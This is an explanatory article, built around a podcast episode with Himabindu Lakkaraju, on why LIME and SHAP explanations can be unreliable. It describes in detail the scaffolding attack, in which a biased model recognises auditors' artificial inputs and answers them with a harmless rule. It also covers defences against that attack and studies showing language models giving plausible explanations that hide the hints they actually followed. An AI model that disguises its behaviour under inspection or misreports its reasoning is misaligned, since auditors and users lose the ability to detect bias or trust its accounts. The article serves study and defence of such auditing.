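# Himabindu Lakkaraju on the Pitfalls of Post Hoc Explanations (TWIML AI Podcast, Episode 387)

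## The episode, and how LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

*AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making with Hima Lakkaraju* (2020) is episode 387 of the TWIML AI Podcast, Sam Charrington's interview programme about machine learning. It came out on 29 June 2020 and lasts about 45 minutes, according to Podknife's listing (2020). It is mainly about the unreliability of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. People have used these methods on models in law, medicine and finance, partly to check whether a model discriminates, but that check is much less useful than it seems if the methods can make a biased model look fair.

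Himabindu (Hima) Lakkaraju is a computer scientist who became an assistant professor at Harvard in January 2020, with posts in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. She came to study model explanations through her doctoral research at Stanford, where she worked with economists and computer scientists on whether an algorithm could help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. In her research statement, *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making*, she reports simulations based on past bail decisions for 758,000 defendants in New York City. By these estimates, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to about 25% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by about 42% with no increase in crime. A real court could get similar results only if judges used the tool. Lakkaraju notes that this depends on how well they can understand and trust it, and most models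 are hard to interpret.

The episode grew out of a keynote, "Understanding the Perils of Black Box Explanations", which Lakkaraju had given online two weeks earlier at *Fair, Data Efficient and Trusted Computer Vision* (2020), a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR. According to TWIML's show notes, she went through the talk with Charrington, covering why LIME and SHAP are unreliable and how someone could attack them. They also discussed people's tendency to trust computer systems and her collaborator Cynthia Rudin's view that nobody should use black-box algorithms.

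The notes link four papers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lakkaraju co-wrote the other two. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), written with Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, presents the attack, and "How do I fool you?" discusses misleading explanations and the trust users place in them. She returned to the podcast on 17 August 2020 for episode 401, TWIML's Model Explainability Forum, a panel discussion that also covered attacks on explanation methods.

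### Why people want explanations

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. A large neural network is a black box even to the engineers who trained it. A commercial risk score may be quite simple and still be a black box to the judge who reads it.

Lakkaraju's teaching slides, *Explainable Machine Learning*, use invented examples to show why different people might want a model's predictions explained. In one, a model labels a defendant risky to release. If the judge could see that race and gender drove the label, she could disregard it. A second model predicts illness from cold and cough symptoms for men, but from the patient's ID number for women. A doctor who knew this would stop relying on it for women, and a regulator would refuse to approve it. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, which in the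 slides means raising their salary by 50,000 and paying their credit card bills on time for three months.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite a documented case in which patient ID correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and test data. A model that learned this correlation would score well in testing but fail on new patients, and someone who looked only at its predictions would have great trouble finding out why.

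One answer is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. But sometimes such a model is not accurate enough, or the only model available is a company's proprietary one. The remaining option is a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's decisions that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model.

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction with feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to it. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income or a word in an email. To get the scores, both methods use perturbations, which are altered copies of a real input, and measure how the model's output changes. They only need to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, without access to its internals, so the same software works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees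 or a commercial scoring model whose workings are secret.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that it explains one prediction at a time, and "model-agnostic" means that it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce it with the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME gives the doctor a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

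LIME assumes that a model may behave in a complicated way over all possible inputs but simply near any one of them, just as a short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight. It fits that straight line in four steps.

1. It makes many perturbations of the input. For a text it removes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches. For a row in a table, as DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* documents, it draws new numbers from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training data, and new categories according to the training distribution.
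2. It sends every perturbation to the black box and records the output.
3. It gives each perturbation a weight according to how close it is to the original input.
4. It fits a small linear model, meaning a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs, so that the close perturbations matter most. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

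Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the perturbations z. The black box is f, so f(z) is its output for z, such as the probability of flu, and g(z) is the simple model's output for the same perturbation. Strictly, g receives a simplified version of z that records only which words or patches are present. The bracket is the gap between the two outputs, and squaring it makes large gaps count for much more than small ones.

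The weight π(z) measures how close z is to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A perturbation at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets less than 0.02. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. They set it to zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which caps the length of the explanation. Finding the exact minimum under this cap is intractable, so LIME first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those K by least squares.

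Explanations of this kind can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME showed that on one post the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The high accuracy depended on quirks of that collection and would not have carried over to other text. LIME worked well here, on a classifier that nobody had designed to mislead.

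The same paper describes two limits of its method. First, the simplified features may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches will show that it relies on the tone. Second, the model may be so irregular, even close to the input, that no linear model fits it well. For the second problem, the paper proposes measuring how well g matches f and reporting the result to the user. That is sensible, but LIME would take the measurement on the same perturbations it used to fit g. A good match shows that the simple model imitates the black box on altered copies of the input, but not whether the black box treats real patients the same way.

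### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all describe a prediction as a baseline plus one score per feature. To determine the right scores, their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

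Dividing a prediction among features is difficult because each feature's contribution depends on which others are already known. In an invented example, a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.2 with neither income nor debt known, 0.6 with income only, 0.3 with debt only, and 0.9 with both. Income raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added after debt. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over every possible order.

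| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

So income gets 0.5 and debt gets 0.2. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the baseline of 0.2 and the final score of 0.9. This is the additivity in SHAP's name. It always holds for exact SHAP values, and it makes the scores easy to read because the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline is divided among the features.

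The averaging loses some information. Alone, income adds 0.4 and debt adds 0.1, a total of 0.5, but together they add 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from the combination, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell that part of them came from the combination.

With more than two features the calculation is the same, only longer. If F is the set of all M features, the score of feature i is

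φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half, as in the table.

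Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only scores of the baseline-plus-sum form that have three properties. First, the scores add up to the prediction. Second, a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score does not fall. LIME's own choice of weights does not guarantee the first and third properties.

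The proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it takes f(S) as given, and calculating f(S) is difficult. Most models cannot run on an incomplete application, so the lender's score "with income only" is undefined until someone chooses what to enter for debt. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, which would require knowing what debts people with this income tend to have. That is hard to work out, so in practice people usually assume that the features are independent and fill in debts from other people.

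Kernel SHAP, the version of the method that works on any model, does this. According to the SHAP software's documentation, it simulates a missing feature by substituting the values that feature takes in a background dataset. The background is often a sample of the training data, typically 50 to 500 rows according to the documentation of a similar package from ModelOriented. To get the score "with income only", Kernel SHAP keeps the applicant's income, inserts the debts from each of, say, 100 background rows, and averages the 100 outputs.

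Kernel SHAP also has to limit how many feature sets it evaluates, because the number of possible sets doubles with every feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets. By default, the SHAP software uses 2M + 2,048 evaluations for each prediction, where M is the number of features, or 2,088 for twenty features. It then estimates the scores from those evaluations by weighted linear regression, minimising the same expression as LIME. Slack and colleagues point out that the two methods differ mainly in their choice of π and Ω, which LIME sets by rule of thumb and Kernel SHAP derives from game theory.

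The derivation removes Ω, and π no longer measures closeness. For a model with four features, a perturbation that keeps three of the applicant's values and replaces one gets a weight of 0.25. One that keeps one value and replaces three also gets 0.25, and one that keeps two gets 0.125. The perturbations that resemble the applicant least can therefore get as much weight as any other in Kernel SHAP, while LIME gives them almost none.

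Many of these perturbations combine values that no real person has. For example, Kernel SHAP can combine an applicant's age of 22 with 30 years of employment from a background row. LIME produces similar combinations because it can draw each column of a table separately. An ordinary model still returns a score for these inputs, and that score goes into the explanation with the others. Because both methods rely on a model's outputs for artificial inputs, their explanations describe how it treats real people only if it treats artificial inputs the same way.

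## How a biased model can look fair to LIME and SHAP

An owner can hide a model's discrimination by building it to treat artificial inputs differently from real ones. Slack and colleagues imagine an owner who needs a regulator's approval to use a discriminatory model for decisions about bail, parole or credit. The regulator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. So the regulator runs LIME or SHAP, and will refuse approval if race or gender appears to drive the predictions.

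The owner can exploit the fact that many perturbations are off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model receives in real use. Slack and colleagues plotted real defendants' records and LIME's perturbations of them together in two dimensions, and the perturbations covered a very different area from the real records. If the difference shows up even in two dimensions, a classifier that has all the features can easily learn to separate real inputs from perturbed ones.

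### The scaffolded classifier

The attack wraps the biased model in a scaffolded classifier, which sorts each input into real or artificial and then applies one of two rules:

f(x) = b(x) if x looks like a real case

f(x) = h(x) otherwise

Here f is the black box that the regulator queries, b is the biased rule and h is a harmless one.

Suppose b approves men for loans and rejects women, while h depends only on the size of the repayments relative to income. A woman applies, and b rejects her. To explain the rejection, LIME perturbs her application, and the scaffolded classifier sends nearly all the perturbed versions to h. LIME therefore fits its simple model g almost entirely to h's outputs, which change with the repayments but not with gender. As a result, g gives repayments a large weight and gender a weight near zero, even though b rejected her only because of her gender.

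If h is simple, g will also fit the recorded outputs very well, so the measure of fit that LIME's inventors suggested showing to users would not warn them.

### Tests on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tried the attack on three datasets that are common in fairness research. COMPAS holds the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, about half of them African American. The news organisation ProPublica collected the records to study a risk score that some US courts use. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and its sensitive feature is the white share of the population. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men.

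The biased rule for COMPAS labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The rule for Communities and Crime used only the racial make-up of the community, and the one for German Credit used only gender. For the harmless rule, Slack and colleagues added a decoy column of random values, unrelated to race, to the first two datasets. For German Credit they used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They then explained the model's predictions for the tenth of each dataset they had held back for testing.

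Without scaffolding, LIME and SHAP both ranked the sensitive feature first. The table shows how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place, and how often the version built to fool SHAP still made the same prediction as the biased rule on real cases.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Match with biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
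| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

Before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the decoy a weight of 0 for one COMPAS defendant. After the attack, race had a weight of 0 and the decoy had 0.42. In a similar example, SHAP's score for race shrank a good deal but did not fall to zero.

With two decoys, the harmless rule depended on whether the two random values differed, so neither was informative alone. LIME ranked the decoys as the top two features in nearly every case, but the attack became weaker against SHAP. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's additivity. When no single feature stands out, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, including race.

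### Where the attack falls short

The versions built against LIME reproduced the biased rule on every real case, so the owner lost nothing. The versions built against SHAP were less useful to the owner. A random decoy agrees with any rule about half the time, so a 75% match on Communities and Crime implies that roughly half of the real communities got the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues call these versions "slightly less effective", which understates the problem. However, the poor match may depend on details of the setup. Carmichael and Scheirer reran the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) and got a match of 97% with one decoy and 99% with two on the same dataset.

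The attack also depends on telling real inputs from artificial ones. Slack and colleagues varied how well the scaffold did this on COMPAS, measuring it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. LIME kept ranking race first until the score neared 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate scaffold hid race completely. If a dataset's features were nearly independent, the artificial inputs would look much like real ones, and the scaffold would struggle to tell them apart.

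The owner must also guess which method the regulator will use. Models built to defeat LIME did not defeat SHAP, and those built to defeat SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing LIME's settings did not protect the regulator.

With SHAP on COMPAS, race still ranked first for 16% of defendants when one decoy was used and 33% when two were used. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the results when it says that the explanations do not flag the sensitive feature as important "for any of the test instances". A regulator who read ten randomly chosen explanations would have about an 83% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once with one decoy, and 98% with two, which should be enough to start an investigation. The evidence that a biased model can pass inspection is strong for LIME but much weaker for SHAP.

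The biased rules that Slack and colleagues tested were also extreme. If a model labels every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else, a regulator with a file of real cases can find this out by counting the decisions for each group, without any explanation method. Scaffolding cannot hide the pattern, because the model applies the biased rule to real cases. Counting is less conclusive when the bias is milder, since a modest gap between groups could come from legitimate differences in their records. A regulator would most want an explanation for these milder biases, which the experiments did not test.

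Slack (2022) describes in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* how later research extended the attacks to other kinds of explanation, including counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant a change that would have led to approval.

### Defences

One defence is to make the perturbations realistic, so that a scaffold cannot pick them out. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) was an early attempt for LIME. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tried it on LIME, SHAP and an older Shapley-value method called IME. Their title refers to the scandal over cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. They replaced the usual perturbations with records from data generators, models that learn the patterns in the training data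 and produce similar records. They also gave the attacker the same generators, which made their test fairer.

The best generator, a set of random decision trees, made LIME much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit, and helped SHAP less. It barely helped LIME on Communities and Crime, where many features are shares that must add up to 100%. Generators tend to break such strict relationships, and a scaffold can learn to spot the violations. Another generator made LIME easier to deceive. IME, which fills in features with existing values from the data, was fairly robust without any change.

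This defence has drawbacks. The new sampling considerably changed LIME's explanations even for models that weren't built to hide bias, although it hardly changed SHAP's. The regulator also needs the training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to it. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several similar defences. One draws SHAP's replacement values from people similar to the applicant, and another constrains the perturbations. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, experts have to write these constraints by hand.

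Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the scaffold. Their auditor collects realistic cases, records the model's outputs for them, and checks whether its output for each perturbation matches its outputs for the most similar of those cases. If the classifier is scaffolded, many of the outputs won't match, because a different rule produced the outputs for the perturbations. If the mismatch is large enough, the auditor concludes that the owner is cheating. The auditor can also discard the suspicious perturbations, draw new ones, and run LIME or SHAP on those that remain.

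On the same three datasets, this method caught every attack without a false alarm if the auditor chose the right threshold. Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12, because an honest model on COMPAS scored almost as high as a scaffolded one on Communities and Crime. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model could easily miss such a narrow range. Filtering out the suspicious perturbations restored most of the explanations, but in one test on Communities and Crime, race returned only to second place in LIME's ranking. Realistic cases can be expensive to collect, and the method needs many queries, which the auditor must spread out to avoid alerting the owner. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test an owner who cheats only some of the time.

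Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, instead dropped the usual assumption that the features are independent. Their method fills in missing features only with values that fit the known ones, which keeps the inputs on the data manifold, the region of realistic inputs. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs then get the same explanation, so a scaffold can't change its explanation by behaving differently on unrealistic ones. The method requires either first learning how the features depend on one another or training an extra model to estimate the scores for each model being examined.

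They tested it on a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a second version with a penalty for reacting to the person's recorded sex. It made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of people, but the ordinary Shapley score for sex fell to zero. The new method gave similar scores to both versions. This concealment is subtler than scaffolding because the second network needs no detector. It can get much of the same information from other features correlated with sex.

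Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, regard this behaviour as a fault, because the method gives credit to features that the model never uses. They tested a model that used only one of two strongly correlated features, and the method ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of the data points. The disagreement is about what it means for a model to rely on a feature. Frye and colleagues' scores measure what information the predictions carry, which is what a regulator worried about stand-ins for sex needs to know. The objection is right for an engineer debugging the model, who needs to know which inputs it computes with.

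Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which fills in missing features in the ordinary way but ignores unrealistic combinations. They repeated the scaffolding attack on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and the decoys first in none. The test favoured the defence because the scaffold and ManifoldShap used the same boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs. A regulator would not know which boundary the model's owner had used. A strict boundary gives more protection against manipulation but also discards comparisons that help isolate what each feature does.

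A simpler idea is to combine LIME and SHAP. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first replicated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. They mostly used the original code, so this confirms the published numbers but is not a fresh test of the idea. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score withstood more accurate scaffolds than SHAP alone could, and it failed less abruptly than LIME. But they acknowledge that they tested it only against scaffolds built for LIME or for SHAP, not against one built for the combination. There is reason to think the combination can be fooled, because an owner who drives LIME's score for race to zero also drives the combined score for race to zero.

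Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no such repair can be complete. They reason that, for any explanation method that only queries a model, someone could build a model that behaves fairly on the queries and unfairly in use, so passing the check can never certify fairness. Their proof sketch requires the queries to differ from the cases the model will later handle, so an auditor can avoid this problem by using real cases that the owner cannot recognise as a test. The owner can still show the auditor one model and deploy another. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines this problem for direct checks of outcomes and proves a lower bound on the unfairness that a strategic company can always get away with after an audit of limited size. Larger audits and stricter tolerances reduce the bound but do not bring it to zero.

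### When nobody is cheating

Most model owners don't use a scaffold, and a model without one doesn't switch rules when it receives a perturbed input. But its training doesn't ensure sensible predictions on inputs outside the training distribution.

Frye and colleagues measured how much harm this can do, using artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. Each data point had 20 features, which normally moved together. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features moved the opposite way from the rest. They trained an ordinary model that found the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of why a point is an outlier should give the five highest scores to those five features. A quarter of the ordinary Shapley explanations failed this test when the data had the least noise, and two-thirds failed when it had the most. The method had mixed values from different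 points, which broke the normal pattern and created new outliers. Scores that stayed on the data manifold failed far less often.

The features in this experiment were unusually closely related, so its error rates do not apply to lending or bail. The experiment still shows that a standard method can give wrong explanations of an accurate model built in good faith. Popoola and Sheppard add that the errors may affect some groups more than others, because local approximations tend to be worse for people from groups with little data. Nobody has the correct explanation of a real lending model to compare against, so a loan officer who reads a wrong one can judge it only by how plausible it seems.

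## Why people trust explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation seems more plausible when it lists the factors its reader hopes to find. Lakkaraju and the University of Pennsylvania's Osbert Bastani tested whether someone could exploit this to make people trust a bad model. They posted the work in 2019 and published it in 2020.

Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match the model's. Faithfulness is whether the explanation names the factors the model really used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Developers of explanation methods usually aim for fidelity because they assume that an explanation that matches a biased model's decisions will also reveal the bias. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that this assumption can fail completely.

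### A perfect match that gives the wrong reason

Their proof concerns explanations that describe a whole model, such as a short list of rules, rather than one prediction at a time. Such an explanation E makes its own predictions, which are easy to compare with those of the black box B. The fidelity of E is 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the share of real cases on which the two disagree.

Suppose the data has two features, x₁ and x₂, which always have the same value. People want a model to use x₁ and object to it using x₂. The black box predicts "yes" when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts "yes" when x₁ is at least zero. Their predictions match in every case, so the explanation has 100% fidelity, but it leaves out x₂, the only feature the model uses.

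For example, imagine a town where everyone in one postcode belongs to the same ethnic group and nobody from that group lives elsewhere. If a lender's model rejects people for belonging to that group, the explanation "it rejects people from this postcode" matches all its decisions. Unlike the deception in a scaffolded classifier, this match doesn't depend on artificial inputs, so checking the explanation against real applicants won't expose the error. Someone would have to find or invent a case where ethnicity and postcode don't match, such as a member of the group who moves across town. As with scaffolding, the explanation hides the reason for the disparity in outcomes but not the disparity itself. The reason matters if the law forbids using ethnicity or if the town's population changes.

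Features rarely match this perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. A misleading explanation exists when the forbidden features can be rebuilt closely enough from the others, and a simple set of rules can do the rebuilding. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it uses the features people want and avoids those they object to. There is then an acceptable explanation that disagrees with the black box on at most this share of cases:

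L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here E is the best simple explanation of any kind, ε_R is the share of cases on which the best acceptable model disagrees with the black box, and ε_A is the fidelity lost by requiring an acceptable explanation of that model. If the three quantities are 1%, 2% and 0%, there is an acceptable explanation with at least 95% fidelity.

The theorem shows that such explanations exist, but Lakkaraju and Bastani's definitions assume that a person trusts a model if its explanation has high fidelity and lists the right features. They tested this assumption with law students.

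### The bail study

They recruited 47 students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest at least some familiarity. The study's dataset covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The students marked which of its 37 features a model should use to predict risk and which it should leave out. They objected most to race and gender, and most favored earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

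Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. The model was a readable list of rules, so they could show some of the students the model itself and find out what they thought of it. One rule labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. For defendants of other races, the rules used criminal history. The model classified 83% of the held-out defendants correctly.

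To explain it, they adapted MUSE, Lakkaraju's earlier method for summarising a model as nested if-then rules. MUSE normally searches for rules that are easy to read and match the model's predictions. The adapted version could also exclude chosen features from the rules and favour rules that included others.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, assigned at random. They answered yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

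| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, including race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the desired features only | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same throughout, and the explanations matched it about equally well. The students' judgments depended on whether they saw race and gender in the explanations, and their written reasons were consistent with this.

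The paper gives no group sizes, but the percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, which makes 40 students, one fewer than the paper reports. On these figures, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, against 15 of the 19 who didn't. This gap is much too large to be chance. The gap between 70% and 88% is only about one student, so the study is no real evidence that adding desired features increases trust. The paper's headline figure, that a misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, would have been half as large if one more student had trusted the model after seeing its rules.

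The students may also have been unusually alert to race and gender, because the researchers had already asked them which features to leave out. They weren't judges, and they answered only one question about a model they had never seen in use. A court choosing such a tool could ask for its error rates and test it on past cases. The experiment is good evidence about first impressions, but we can't infer much from it about what an institution would do after a proper review.

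Lakkaraju and Bastani let the other six students query the model through MUSE. For instance, a student could ask how the model treated defendants of different races and get rules organised by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and querying helps only if the person thinks to ask about race and the model's owner provides a tool that gives accurate answers.

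### Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

The misleading explanations in the bail study hid the model's flaw, but a later trial with clinicians tested explanations that showed a model's flaw. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the results. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used case descriptions, chest X-rays and advice from an AI model to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 participants received them and 231 did not.

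Without any AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not make up the loss. The heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density reveals a patient's age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Even an explanation that points to the real cause of an error may not help, because the clinician must know how to read the heat map and also realise that the highlighted area is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

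Research on unrigged models suggests that explanations improve people's task performance only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments with 4,589 participants in total. People did better with an explained AI model than with no AI, but only slightly better than with the AI's advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

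Medical studies have found similar results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) covers 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and reduced performance in two. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the better experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

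Some results are more favourable to explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), laypeople using AI to interpret radiology reports were more likely to reach the right answer with an explanation. The 2025 medical review also mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation of incorrect advice, as they should if the explanation is good. These studies are compatible with the X-ray trial if an explanation helps only when its reader can recognise the mistake in it.

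A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some participants received correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. They picked up faulty ways of reasoning and understood the task less well after the AI's help ended. An evaluation that measured only whether the advice was correct would miss this harm.

### Language models that explain themselves

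Users can ask a language model to explain its output without using LIME or SHAP. In an interview for *Community Perspective*, published by the AI2050 research fellowship programme, Lakkaraju calls these models "deceptively explainable". She says their explanations convince doctors because they list the factors a doctor would use. But when researchers change those factors in the input, the output sometimes stays the same, which shows that the explanation is plausible but not faithful to the model.

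Lakkaraju does not find this surprising. Companies train language models on answers that people preferred, and the models also learn from medical literature which factors doctors consider. A model can therefore explain an answer as a doctor would, even when it reached that answer in some other way.

Persuasive prose can also increase people's reliance on AI without improving their judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions using AI predictions and explanations written by a language model. The explanations appeared to make people follow the AI more often, but not decide more accurately. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none.

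#### Hints that the models leave out

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers often plant a reason in the prompt. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint added, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they asked it to explain why. Another language model judged whether the explanation relied on the hint, and its judgments matched those of human raters about 93% of the time.

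| Where the hinted answer came from | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 54% | 68% | 36% | 66% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 26% | 54% | 9% | 14% |
| Metadata around the question | 0% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Code for grading the answers | 14% | 4% | 3% | 14% |

The table gives the share of explanations that relied on the hint. The models' explanations mentioned a person's opinion far more often than a hint hidden in metadata. The rate also varied with the person's status. Llama's explanations cited a Stanford professor in 21% of cases and a taxi driver in 2%.

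The test may exaggerate the problem. GPT-4o switched to the answer in the unauthorised-access hint on only 50 of 832 questions. Language models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so the hint may not have caused all 50 switches, and an explanation that didn't mention the hint could have been accurate. The models were also old by 2026, and the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are based on 50 examples per hint.

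In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Random inconsistency can't explain a change this large, so this result is harder to dismiss. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would see a medical argument for a wrong answer, with no sign that the answer came from the hint.

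Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models needed the evidence they cited. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

This result is weaker than it looks because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, deleting one step cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. A model could rely on all these clues and still give the same answer without the silver hair.

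The medical study also wrongly concludes that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. It compares the share of wrong answers that the deletions corrected with the share of right answers that they spoiled, but the models had given far fewer wrong answers to begin with. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the deletions, so they harmed more answers than they improved.

In a separate part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The test was small and didn't measure faithfulness, but it suggests that patients would have trouble noticing a poor answer that reads well.

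#### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

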